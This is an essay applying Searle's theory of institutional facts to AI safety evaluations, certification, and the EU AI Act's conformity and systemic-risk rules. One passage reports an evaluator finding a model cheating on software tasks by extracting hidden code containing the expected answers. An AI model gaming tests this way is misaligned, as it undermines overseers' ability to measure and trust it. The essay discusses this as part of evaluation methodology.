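# Is passing a safety evaluation an institutional fact? Searle's account and the gaming of AI certification

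## What does Searle mean by an institutional fact?

An institutional fact is a fact that can hold only where people accept a certain system of rules. Examples are that someone is married, owns a house, or has won a game of chess. The distance from the earth to the sun, by contrast, would be the same if people had never existed, and philosophers call this a brute fact. The best-known account of institutional facts is that of John Searle, an American philosopher of language and mind at the University of California, Berkeley. He wanted to know how a world made of physical particles can also contain money, governments and marriages. His two main books on the subject appeared in 1995 and 2010.

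The same puzzle arises whenever an organisation issues a verdict. When a company or government body announces that an AI system has passed a safety evaluation, somebody has run tests and recorded the results, and somebody has also given the system a standing it didn't have before. It is hard to say how much of "passed" refers to each without a way to tell them apart, and Searle's theory offers one.

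### Anscombe's grocer

Searle's account builds on Anscombe's *On Brute Facts* (1958). Anscombe imagined a customer who uses Hume's argument to dispute a grocer's bill. The customer admits ordering the potatoes, receiving them and being sent a bill, but says that these are matters of fact, and that nobody may infer what someone "owes" from what "is".

Anscombe replied that owing the grocer consists only in the order, the delivery and the bill. The debt requires the institution of buying and selling as a background, but the statement "I owe the grocer" doesn't describe that institution, just as "I gave someone a shilling" doesn't describe the British currency.

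Anscombe used "brute" as a relative word. Carting potatoes to a house and leaving them there is brute compared with supplying the household with potatoes. Supplying them is brute compared with being owed for them, and the debt is brute compared with the fact that the customer is solvent. Searle later used the word only for facts that need no institution at all, and it has that narrower sense from here on.

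Anscombe also noticed that the step from the lower description to the higher one holds only in normal circumstances. The same order, delivery and bill might be a scene in an amateur film, and then nobody owes anything. If the grocer has arranged for a stranger to take the potatoes away soon afterwards, he has not supplied them. She thought nobody could list every such exception, because one can always imagine another. People do not normally look for them either, and she remarked in passing that this is why deception is always possible. But not every odd circumstance is an exception, since a customer who suddenly loses everything and goes to prison still owes for the potatoes.

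### Rules of thumb and rules of the game

The other half of the idea came from John Rawls. Hindriks traces Searle's debt to both of them in *Constitutive Rules, Language, and Ontology*. In 1955 Rawls separated two ways of thinking about rules. In the first, a rule is a summary of past decisions. Someone who has several times judged it kinder not to tell the truth when a dying person asks about their illness may make that a rule. The illness, the question and the answer would all exist without the rule, and anyone may drop the rule when it gives a bad result.

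Other rules define a practice. A person alone in a field can run, throw a ball and swing a bat, but cannot steal a base, because stealing a base exists only inside baseball. Rawls imagined a batter who asks for a fourth strike because four would be best on this occasion. It would be charitable to assume he is joking. He can argue that baseball would be better with four strikes, but that is a proposal to change the game, and he still gets only three under the current rules.

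Searle turned this into a contrast between regulative and constitutive rules. Butchard and D'Amico (2018) write in *Searle on Normativity and Institutional Metaphysics* that he introduced these ideas in his first book, *Speech Acts* (1969), where he used them in replying to G. E. Moore's charge that a naturalist philosophy commits a fallacy if it makes any claims about value. So the theory, like the example of the grocer's bill, began with the question of how an "ought" can come out of an "is".

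A regulative rule governs something that people could do anyway. Searle's example in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) is the rule to drive on the right, since people could drive without it. A constitutive rule makes a new activity possible. Searle observes that chess did not begin as people pushing bits of wood around on boards, with rules added later to prevent collisions. Players who abandon most of the rules of chess are no longer playing it. Constitutive rules are still not arbitrary in the way conventions are. It is a rule that checkmate wins the game, but only a convention that the king is larger than the pawn, since a set with a tiny king would work just as well.

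The two sorts of rule also differ in form. A regulative rule has the form "Do X" or "If Y, do X", while a constitutive rule has the form "X counts as Y in context C". As Searle had already seen in 1969, this makes it hard to understand how anyone could break the rule about what checkmate is. A driver can break a speed limit, but a position on the board either satisfies the rule for checkmate or is not checkmate. A player who announces a mate that isn't there is mistaken or lying, and the definition stays the same. Hindriks adds that constitutive rules still regulate people indirectly, because communities tend to have a further rule that people should use words correctly. Someone who insists that a genuine banknote is not money is making a mistake, and others may hold it against them.

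### "X counts as Y in context C"

Searle's standard example is American paper currency. A bill from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C).

The X-term is the condition that a thing must meet. Here it covers who issued the bill as well as the paper and ink, so a flawless copy from a private press fails it. (Hindriks points out that the rule ought to mention the Federal Reserve and not the Bureau, so the X-term is evidently hard to state correctly even for a favourite example.) The Y-term is the status that the thing acquires. The context limits where the rule applies, so the same bill may buy nothing in a French bakery. The words "counts as" implicitly refer to people, since, as Hindriks puts it, there is always a group that counts the one thing as the other.

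In chess, X is an arrangement of pieces in which one side attacks the other's king and the king has no legal escape. Y is checkmate, and C is a game in progress. The same arrangement in a shop window is not checkmate, because nobody is playing a game. X need not involve a physical object. In blindfold chess, for example, the players call out their moves without touching any pieces. Searle (2006) concludes in *Social Ontology* that having a queen means having certain powers of movement within a formal system, whatever piece of wood may mark it.

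Searle concluded that these rules have a mental component because two descriptions of the same thing cannot always be swapped within them. Even if "money" and "the root of all evil" picked out the same thing, it would not follow that Americans, who count the Bureau's bills as money, also count them as the root of all evil. A bill that weighs a gram does so under any description, but what it counts as depends on how people represent it.

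A single rule of this kind looks too thin to support much. Its strength is that the rules stack. Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, builds a marriage this way. Certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering certain sentences counts as making a promise, a certain sort of promise counts as a legal contract, and a certain sort of contract counts as getting married. At each step the Y of one rule becomes the X of the next:

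X₁ counts as Y₁; Y₁ = X₂ counts as Y₂; Y₂ = X₃ counts as Y₃; and so on.

In a marriage, only the noises at the lowest level are brute facts. Someone can dispute the marriage at any level, for example by denying that the words were a promise or that the promise was a contract. The rules also link institutions to one another. Searle has money in a bank account, where his employer put it, and he uses it to pay his taxes. Nearly every noun in that description names another institution.

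### Status, power and acceptance

Counting X as Y gives X a function. People give functions to all sorts of things, even stones, and only then can they judge whether a thing does its job well or malfunctions. Searle's example is the safety valve, which has the function of preventing explosions even if it is so badly made that it prevents none.

Most tools work because of their physical structure. A status function, by contrast, is a function that a thing can perform only because people recognise it as having a certain status. In Searle's parable, a community builds a wall around its dwellings, and the wall keeps people out because it is hard to climb. Over the years it crumbles to a line of stones that is easy to step over. The stones still keep people out, but only because people recognise them as a boundary they are not supposed to cross.

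To recognise a status is mostly to recognise a set of rights and duties, which Searle calls deontic powers. Some are positive, like a president's right to veto a law, and others are negative, like the president's obligation to give a yearly address to Congress. The blog post *Searle on social ontology* (2011) gives the example of a member of the American Philosophical Association, who has a right to attend its annual conference because other people recognise the membership. Searle came to think that every institutional fact is a status function and every status function is a deontic power, as he states in *Status functions and institutional facts* (2015). These powers matter because they give people reasons to act that do not depend on what they want. Someone who has promised to give a lecture has a reason to get out of bed that morning, even if they would rather stay in it.

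In Searle's theory, "collective acceptance" means that people accept something together, as a "we", and not just that many of them privately hold the same opinion. Two violinists in an orchestra are playing together because each plays as part of something that "we" are doing, whereas two who happen to be practising the same piece in neighbouring rooms are not, even if they keep perfect time. Searle holds that this "we" is basic and cannot be built from individual thoughts of the form "I think that you think that I think". Opponents can share it too. Two boxers trying to knock each other down are cooperating in having a fight, while a man who attacks a stranger in an alley is not cooperating with him.

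People can accept an institution without approving of it. Searle uses "acceptance" alongside "recognition" and "acknowledgement", and a tenant who thinks all landlords are thieves still recognises private property by paying rent. People often accept institutions without thinking about it. Money may have evolved without anyone deciding to create it, and in Searle's view status functions work best when nobody notices them. Acceptance applies both to the institution (property in general) and to the particular case (this house is hers), and people can accept one without the other.

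A status is also different from the evidence of it. Nothing in a police officer's body shows that she is one, so she wears a uniform. Searle calls uniforms, wedding rings, passports and certificates status indicators. In an example he takes from the economist Hernando de Soto, people in many poorer countries live on land that all their neighbours regard as theirs, but they have no title deed. On Searle's account they have the status of owners, which gives them some powers among the people who recognise it. But they lack the powers for which others in the wider society require official proof, and no bank will lend against the land. A good part of the value of ownership therefore depends on the deed, even though it is only an indicator.

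### Mind-dependent, and still a matter of fact

Something is money only because people treat it as money. Searle argues that this makes facts about money seem like a matter of opinion only if we confuse the two meanings of "objective" and the two meanings of "subjective".

In the epistemic sense, "objective" and "subjective" describe judgements. The judgement that Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam in 1632 is objective because its truth does not depend on anyone's feelings, whereas the judgement that he was a better artist than Rubens is subjective. In the ontological sense, the words describe how things exist. Mountains are ontologically objective because they exist whether or not anyone notices them, while a pain is ontologically subjective because it exists only when someone feels it. Searle points out that the two distinctions are independent. "Mount Everest is more beautiful than Mount Whitney"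 is a subjective judgement about ontologically objective things, and "I have a pain in my lower back" is objectively true or false even though the pain is ontologically subjective.

Institutional facts, like the sore back, are ontologically subjective, but people can still be right or wrong about them. The twenty-dollar bill is money only in relation to what people think and do, yet anyone can check that it is a twenty-dollar bill. Searle writes of such facts, which include his citizenship and the score of yesterday's baseball game: "If I believe the contrary, I am simply mistaken." A cashier who rejects a genuine note as a forgery, or accepts a forgery as genuine, is mistaken in this way.

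Searle's rough test for whether something depends on minds is to ask whether it could have existed if there had never been any conscious beings. Gravity could have, and so could a piece of metal shaped exactly like a screwdriver, but the metal would not have been a screwdriver. The test has to be corrected for people's attitudes, which could not exist without conscious beings but still do not depend on an observer. If people regard something as a screwdriver, that is a fact about those people.

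Searle holds that for institutional features such as being money, seeming to have the feature comes logically before having it, which limits how wrong everyone can be. If a whole society stopped treating any paper as money, there would be no paper money left to be mistaken about. People can still be wrong about a single note, because the X-term specifies who must have printed it. How much room for error this leaves depends on whether people accept the rule itself or each case under it.

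### From rules to Declarations

Searle later said he thought his 1995 theory was pretty good but saw cases that did not fit it. In some cases, people gain a status without a rule. If a group says often enough that they had better not decide anything until Sally gets here, Sally becomes the boss, though no rule says what makes someone the boss. The philosopher Barry Smith drew his attention to corporations, which have a status but no X. Californian law lets people create a corporation by following a procedure, and no building, object or group of people becomes the corporation. Searle found it ironic that money, his favourite example, was mostly a counterexample too. Most money exists as numbers in a bank's records, and he insists that the records only represent the money.

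To cover these cases, Searle went back to his theory of speech acts, which sorts utterances into five types by how they relate to the world. Assertives, such as statements, are supposed to match how things already are. Directives (orders, requests) and commissives (promises, threats) are supposed to get the world to change to match the words. Expressives, such as an apology for stepping on someone's foot, take the fact for granted and express a feeling about it. Declarations make something true by representing it as true. For example, the person chairing a meeting adjourns it by saying "The meeting is adjourned". The words on a dollar bill work the same way. Officials made the note legal tender by declaring that it was, rather than by reporting a fact or giving an order. Some official utterances, such as a jury's guilty verdict, both report a finding and give it effect.

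The 2010 book, *Making the Social World*, bases its whole account on this last type, the Declaration. In a passage quoted in Dumez (2010), *Comment le monde social est il construit*, Searle says that we, or I, bring a status function into existence by declaring that it exists. This reversed his 1995 position, which Tsohatzidis notes in a review of the book, that Declarations cannot create every institutional fact. For example, a player cannot score a touchdown by saying that he has scored one. The 2010 account keeps constitutive rules but treats them as "standing declarations", which lay down in advance that whatever meets certain conditions will have a certain status. A judge who passes sentence, by contrast, confers a status on one person at that moment. Searle also strengthened his claim that nearly all institutional facts carry deontic powers, and now holds that all of them do. He made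 one exception to the rule about Declarations, for language itself, because a Declaration that created language would have to be made in an earlier language.

The Declaration can be implicit, and it continues after somebody first makes it. Anyone who introduces the president as the president helps to maintain the office. Searle thinks revolutionaries understand this, and that this is why the Russian revolutionaries wanted everybody to say "comrade".

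The 2010 version changes the account only modestly for an institution that runs on written standards. A written standard is a standing declaration, and "X counts as Y in C" still describes how it works. The new version mainly adds a focus on the moment when someone with authority rules on a case.

### What an AI safety evaluation is

A safety evaluation is one or more tests of whether an AI system can or will do serious harm. Evaluators might test what a system can do by asking it to break into a practice computer network, or by checking whether its advice would help an amateur make a biological weapon. They test what it will do by giving it opportunities to misbehave and counting how often it takes them, for instance by complying with harmful requests or deceiving the people it works for. They may also test the safeguards around a model by trying to talk or trick their way past them. Developers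 run such evaluations on their own models before release, and outside organisations run others, including private testing groups and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

People often use "result" to mean a score, a threshold or a verdict. If an evaluator sends a model 1,000 harmful requests and the model complies with 12, the score is 1.2 per cent. The score records what happened on those requests, and it serves as an estimate of how often the model would comply once the public is using it, which nobody can observe directly.

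Somebody chose the threshold, say 2 per cent, and nothing inside the model determines it. Another body might have chosen 1 per cent, and the same model with the same score would have exceeded that threshold.

The verdict is a statement by whoever has the job of deciding that the system did or did not meet the standard. It usually follows from comparing the score with the threshold, but someone still has to make it, and that person may have reasons to withhold it. The test questions may have leaked into the model's training data, or a second test may give a conflicting result. Many evaluations end with a score and no verdict because nobody has set a threshold. And a model can score well against a sensible threshold, receive a signed verdict of "passed", and still be dangerous in a way the test did not cover.

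## Which facts come into being when an AI system passes a safety evaluation?

Suppose a country has a rule that a model counts as "cleared for release" if it complies with fewer than 1 per cent of 2,000 harmful requests in a test by a designated body. A developer submits a model, the body sends the requests, and the model complies with 14 of them, or 0.7 per cent. The body announces that the model has passed, and the developer starts selling it.

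Someone who reads "it passed" in the news could take it to mean any of five things:

1. The model refused nearly all the requests and complied with a few.
2. Its score was 0.7 per cent.
3. The designated body ruled that this score meets the standard.
4. The developer may now release the model.
5. The model is safe to use.

Only some of these facts would hold in a world with no rules about testing. The facts are easy to treat as one because they are all true together when an evaluation works as intended.

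### The replies and the score

The model's replies can fairly be called brute facts here, because the model wrote them whether or not anyone accepts a rule about AI testing. If one of the 14 is a working recipe for a nerve agent, it would work just as well for someone who had never heard of safety evaluations. The replies may not be brute facts in the strictest sense, since a string of characters is a recipe only in some language, and Searle treats language as an institution too.

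The score depends more on people, because somebody has to decide what "complies" means. Suppose eight other replies open with a refusal but then give half the recipe. If the marking guide counts those replies as refusals, the model has complied 14 times and passes. If the guide counts them as compliance, the model has complied 22 times, scores 1.1 per cent and fails, even though its output is the same.

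Real evaluators routinely make choices like this. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the institute marks open-ended answers. Experts in the field write a rubric, a language model grades the answers against it, and staff calibrate the automatic grader against human experts' scores.

METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI systems, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. An evaluator can count such a run as a success, count it as a failure or discard it, and each choice gives a different result. METR (2026) reported that its measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated the cheating.

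So the score depends on a convention, but that alone does not make it an institutional fact. A temperature in degrees Celsius also depends on a convention, and it is not an institutional fact. Anyone with the transcripts and the marking guide can work out the score of 14, even a student with no authority, and nobody acquires a right or a duty by doing so. Searle listed a baseball score among his institutional facts, but a run exists only in baseball, whereas people can ask a model for help making a nerve agent, and get it, outside any test.

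### The verdict and the clearance

Suppose a university group sends the model the same 2,000 requests and also counts 14 compliant replies. The group may even have better evidence if it worked more carefully, but it cannot clear the model, because the rule gives that job to the designated body. In Searle's formula, X is a score below 1 per cent in that body's test, Y is being cleared for release, and C is the country. Without the rule, there would be no clearance for the body to declare. The university group can only report its score, while the body's announcement both reports the score and clears the model. Searle calls a statement that does both, such as a jury's guilty verdict, an assertive declaration.

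The verdict and the permission are separate facts, even though the invented rule produces both at once. The country could keep the standard but repeal its legal effect, and models would still pass, but passing would have no legal consequences. Or it could let a clearance expire after a year, and it would still be true that the model met the standard in March. Real laws differ in the legal consequences they give to a pass.

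The permission is a deontic power held by people and companies, and the model itself acquires no rights. The developer may sell the model, a hospital whose purchasing rules require a cleared model may buy it, and an inspector who could have stopped the sale before the model passed no longer has grounds to do so.

The announcement does not change the model. Its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its replies, stay the same, and so does the rate at which it complies with harmful requests. In 1969 the British philosopher Peter Geach used the term "Cambridge change" for cases in which a new description becomes true of a thing, even if only something else has changed. When a boy outgrows his father, the father becomes shorter than his son, though his own height has not changed. Similarly, a student gets a grade, and perhaps a place on the advanced course, when the examiner signs the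 mark sheet, even if she is asleep at the time.

Searle holds that a Declaration creates its new fact at the moment someone makes it. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with physics. Suppose an official signs the clearance in the capital while the model sits on servers 300 kilometres away. If the signature instantly caused a new feature to appear in the model, the influence would have travelled faster than light, which takes a thousandth of a second to cover that distance.

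Saying that the new feature depends on the signature without being caused by it does not help much, because for some observers the model would still have acquired its clearance before anyone signed. According to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant events came first, if the events are too close in time for light to travel between them.

A more modest reading avoids these problems by treating the signing as the only event. Because of the signing, the words "cleared for release" are now true of the model. Searle could probably accept this, since he already holds that something is money only relative to what people think and do. The modest reading also makes sense of backdating. A professor who marks an essay in June can award a grade that is valid from May without changing the past.

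Passing a safety evaluation cannot make a model any safer in itself, but it can change how much harm the model does, because people act on the result. Suppose a model is released after passing, and the public sends it 100,000 harmful requests a day. If it still complies with 0.7 per cent of them, it will give about 700 harmful replies a day. Before the release it gave the public none, because the public had no access to it.

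### Whether the model is safe

Declaring the model safe does not make it safe. People do have to judge how much harm they will tolerate before they call anything safe, but the model causes harm at some rate whether or not anyone has set a limit.

In the example, the test result is weaker evidence about that rate than the word "passed" suggests. With 14 compliant replies out of 2,000, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.4 to about 1.2 per cent, so the true rate may be above the limit. The system has still definitely passed, because the rule refers to the test result and not to the true rate.

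Chance matters a good deal this close to the limit. A model with a true rate of 1.2 per cent would pass about 18 of every 100 such tests, and one with a true rate of 0.8 per cent, which is under the limit, would fail about 19. The country could have written a more cautious rule requiring the whole interval to lie below 1 per cent. To pass, a model could then comply at most 11 times, and the one in the example would have failed.

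Even the interval accounts only for chance variation in which requests were sampled. It assumes that the 2,000 requests are a random sample of what people will ask, and that the model behaves the same way with testers as with customers. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, cites a warning that audits before deployment may not fully capture how a system behaves once people use it in particular settings.

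Tests of what a model can do leave a similar gap. In June 2026 METR ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It could not, and concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone.

### Benchmarks, standards and certificates

Engineers distinguish between benchmarks, standards and certificates, and *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (Winfield and Studley, 2023) explains how they relate. A benchmark is a standardised set of tests. A standard is a document that experts agree on by consensus and a recognised body approves. It may contain requirements or a test method, sometimes in separate documents, as with personal care robots, where one international standard sets out the safety requirements and a companion document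 sets out the tests. A certificate is an independent body's written assurance that a product meets specific requirements.

In the invented country, the 2,000 requests are the benchmark, the 1 per cent limit is part of the standard, and the clearance serves as the certificate. Winfield and Studley call benchmarks informal standards because a research community can develop them without a standards body's drafting and approval procedures. A developer whose model scores highest on a benchmark can advertise the result but gains no new permissions.

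Standards are voluntary by default. A British company may ignore a British Standard unless a regulation requires it, though a customer can make it a commercial necessity by putting it in a contract. The legal effect comes from the regulation or the contract, and it can depend on where the product is used. Winfield and Studley point out that a personal care robot in a care home arguably falls under the UK's workplace safety regulator, while the same robot in a private home was under no regulator when they wrote. The robot and the standard are the same in both places, so the only difference is the context, which is the C in Searle's formula.

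NTIA separates the steps in much the same way for AI. An independent evaluation has to come first. Certification then adds an independent body's statement that the system has met criteria set beforehand. If a government makes certification compulsory before release, it has created a licence. The criteria have to be set beforehand because otherwise the model has no standard to meet. An evaluator who sees a score of 0.7 per cent and only then considers whether it is good enough is giving an opinion, though perhaps an excellent one.

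### Evaluators who report and do not certify

Some of the best-known outside testing of advanced models does not end in a verdict. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading systems before and after launch. In *Early lessons*, which predates its change of name in February 2025 and is still on its website, the institute calls the science "too nascent for independent evaluations to act as a 'certification' function". According to a similar summary by the British trade association techUK (2024), the tests give early warning of possible harm but do not label a system "safe" or "unsafe", the institute is not a regulator, and developers decide what to release.

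The AI Security Institute says it gives governments an empirical basis for deciding whether, when and how to intervene. It has also said that it cannot test every model that companies release, so a model it hasn't tested has not failed an evaluation. *Early lessons* describes a longer-term aim of defining in advance which results would put a model above a threshold for dangerous capabilities. That definition would supply an X-term, but somebody would still have to attach a status to it.

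Outsiders sometimes already see a test by the institute as conferring a status. *What the UK's AI Security Institute means for buyers, not builders*, from the British business publication Raconteur, refers to a "trusted vendor" stamp that the institute can provide, but warns that the institute does not assess how a model will affect a particular organisation. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, by contrast, reports that some people argue the tests cannot be a basis for declaring a model safe or unsafe, because testing methods differ from country to country. If enough buyers treated a test by the institute as a stamp, it might begin to work as one even though the institute had not issued a verdict, much as Sally became the boss without any rule.

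METR says it publishes research and assessments so that the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions. In September 2026 it reported on its tests of whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 might greatly speed up AI research at the company. METR was even more explicit, writing that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold" in Anthropic's policies. It also did not try to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model reliably does what its developers intend.

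Anthropic made the determinations itself, in the *System Card* (2026) it published for the model the same day. The *System Card* treats the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons, but not new ones. Anthropic released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models. It also judged that the model was far from able to replace Anthropic's research staff, and added that external testing was consistent with this. A developer can therefore cite an outside evaluator's findings in support of a verdict that the evaluator never gave.

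The two can also disagree. In November 2026 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had extensive access to non-public data, so this is an informed opinion about whether a condition was met. But it is not an official finding under Anthropic's policy, just as the university group's count of 14 was not a clearance.

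An earlier note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, shows what is missing when testing confers no status. METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under a confidentiality agreement, with no right or responsibility to disclose its findings outside the companies, and nobody formally expected the work to inform decisions about deployment. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. Apart from access, the things METR lacked were all deontic powers of an evaluator, so running good tests would not have been enough to make it an auditor.

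Some of this has since changed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. These agreements strengthen METR's standing, but METR still does not pass or fail the models it examines. Its November summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 consists of what METR calls observations, with phrases such as "we believe" and "we are uncertain".

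Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff writing in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Cotra's reasons are that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly check. In Searle's terms, people have not yet agreed on an X. A body could still declare that models had passed, but it would be unclear what passing meant.

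Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a form of testing that falls between a report and a certificate. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, wants evaluators with access inside the companies to verify or falsify the developers' own safety claims. If a developer claims that its model complies with fewer than 1 per cent of harmful requests, the evaluator would say whether the evidence supports that claim. This verdict would not by itself permit or forbid anything. Apollo warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

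## What rights and duties does a pass create today?

Searle's theory suggests that we can check whether a pass has given anyone a status by asking who may or must do something because of it. In the invented country, only developers with a pass could sell their models. The verdicts Apollo proposes would not change anyone's legal position. Most real schemes fall between these two, and in some a test result gives the developer duties but no permissions.

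A duty to take a test is separate from the effect of passing it. If a law requires a developer to hire an auditor every year, the developer owes that duty whatever the auditor finds. The annual audits in Illinois's SB 315 are one example, and the December 2026 deadlines for hiring auditors in a White House accord on AI are another. The developer gains something from a good audit only if a further rule provides for it.

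### From a technical standard to the right to sell

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is the closest real counterpart to the invented rule. It classes two groups of AI uses as "high-risk". Annex III covers uses such as identifying people by their faces and sorting job applications. Annex I covers AI in products, such as lifts, that have to meet older EU safety laws. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops and sells it, has to meet requirements that include risk management, data quality and human oversight.

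Under the Act, permission to sell is the last in a series of statuses, each a condition for the next, as in Searle's account of marriage. No single rule turns a test result into that permission.

Technical standards are at the bottom. European standards bodies write them to explain how to meet the Act's requirements, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can publish a reference to a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. Under *Article 40* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a system that conforms to a standard referenced there "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the requirements the standard covers.

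Listing a standard in the Official Journal turns it from technical guidance into a source of legal advantage, although its text stays the same. If there is a dispute over a system that follows the standard, an inspector who thinks the system falls short has to show why. A provider may still ignore the standard and prove compliance some other way.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the Commission can write "common specifications" with the same effect as a standard when no suitable standard exists. A provider that departs from them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Under the Act, some systems that meet the conditions of a separate EU law on the cybersecurity of digital products are also "deemed" to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. "Deemed" is stronger than "presumed",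 and lawyers usually read it as closing the question.

The next level is conformity assessment, the procedure for establishing that a system meets the requirements. Providers assess most Annex III systems themselves, without an outside examiner. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, this is the procedure in seven of the eight areas that the annex lists.

The exception is biometrics, such as face recognition. A provider that has fully applied the official standards can either check its own system or hire a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated. If there are no standards or common specifications to apply, or the provider has applied only part of a standard, it must use the notified body. A lack of standards therefore gives the outside assessor more power. When the system is for police or immigration authorities, a public regulator replaces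 the notified body. Annex I products follow the procedure in their own product law, with the AI requirements added.

The provider then signs a declaration that the system meets the requirements. This is an assertive declaration in Searle's sense, but an unusual one because it places a duty on the speaker, whereas a jury's guilty verdict changes the defendant's position and not the jury's. Under the European Commission's *Article 47*, a provider that draws up the declaration "shall assume responsibility for compliance". The provider must keep the document up to date and have it ready for inspectors for ten years after the system goes on the market.

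The CE mark, which also appears on chargers and toys, is the public sign of all this, what Searle calls a status indicator. For software, the European Commission's *Article 48* allows a digital mark, which users must be able to reach easily through the interface or a machine-readable code. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the mark. Buyers can therefore tell whether an outsider checked the system, though probably few know to look.

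### What a certificate permits, and how long it lasts

A notified body that finds a system compliant issues a certificate. The certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for an Annex I system, and the provider can have it extended after a reassessment. If the body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. The provider can appeal.

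The status also belongs to a particular version of the system. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's copy, a provider that substantially modifies its system has to go through a new assessment, even if the existing customer keeps using it. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Tying the status to a version matters more for AI than for most products, because retraining a model is far easier than rebuilding a lift.

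A certificate also depends on its issuer's standing. If a national authority withdraws a notified body's designation, the body's certificates can stay valid for nine months, but only if the authorities confirm that the systems pose no risk and another notified body agrees in writing to take responsibility for them. Certificates issued "unduly" get no grace period, and the authority must make the body suspend or withdraw them.

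The exceptions to the rules show most clearly what a pass permits. A regulator may authorise a high-risk system to go on the market before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. In an emergency, police may start using such a system without that authorisation, provided they request it without undue delay. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced.

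Suppose the system was a face-recognition tool that had correctly identified a suspect. The police would still have to discard the match, because they would no longer have permission to use it.

Even a full pass doesn't guarantee a place on the market, because the European Commission's *Article 82* lets a regulator order corrections to a compliant system it finds risky.

### A status that nobody needs yet

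Very little of this binds anyone in December 2026. In July the EU adopted an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards were late and national governments had been slow to set up their assessment systems. The new dates appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*:

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Rules for notified bodies | 2 August 2025 |
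| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Rules on standards, assessment, certificates and CE marks | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements and provider duties for Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements and provider duties for Annex I systems | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators postponed the requirements for systems and the provider's duty to meet them, but not the rules for conferring the status. A company that has its recruitment software assessed early may impress customers and will have less to do later. But until December 2027, the assessment gives it no more right to sell than an unassessed competitor has.

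Even after that, the transitional provisions in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* will exempt high-risk systems that were already on the market when the rules began to apply, unless their designs later change significantly. So two identical recruitment tools, one launched on 1 December 2027 and the other on 3 December, would be in different legal positions. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs don't change. The context C in Searle's formula therefore includes a launch date and a type of customer as well as a territory.

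### Results that bring duties

The Act has no certificate or CE mark for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The status that matters for them is "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", which developers would usually rather avoid. The provider of such a model has extra duties, including evaluating the model, reducing the risks it poses and reporting serious incidents.

The European Commission's *Article 51* gives two ways for a model to acquire this status. A model with "high impact capabilities" has it under a general rule, which matches a standing Declaration in Searle's later theory. The Commission can also confer it on a particular model by its own decision, which matches a one-off Declaration.

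Measuring capabilities is difficult, so the Act uses a stand-in. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the numbers that the developer adjusts in training and tokens are fragments of text. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 16 trillion tokens uses about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations and falls just below the line. With 17 trillion tokens it uses about 1.02 × 10²⁵ and goes over. It is hard to believe that the last trillion tokens make the model dangerous, but they do change what its developer has to do.

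A provider can rebut the presumption. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that its model will meet it. The provider may argue at the same time that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the classification stands. This resembles Anscombe's point about the potatoes, that the step from a lower description to a higher one holds in normal circumstances, except that here the law specifies who must prove that the circumstances are abnormal.

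A developer could presumably offer good safety-test results as part of such an argument. If the argument succeeded, the results would free the developer from real duties, which is about the closest a general-purpose model can come to passing under the Act. But the compute rule applies to models based on their size, so the exception would have to rest on something special about the model. A provider whose model the Commission has designated individually can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

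These duties are already in force, unlike those for high-risk systems. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

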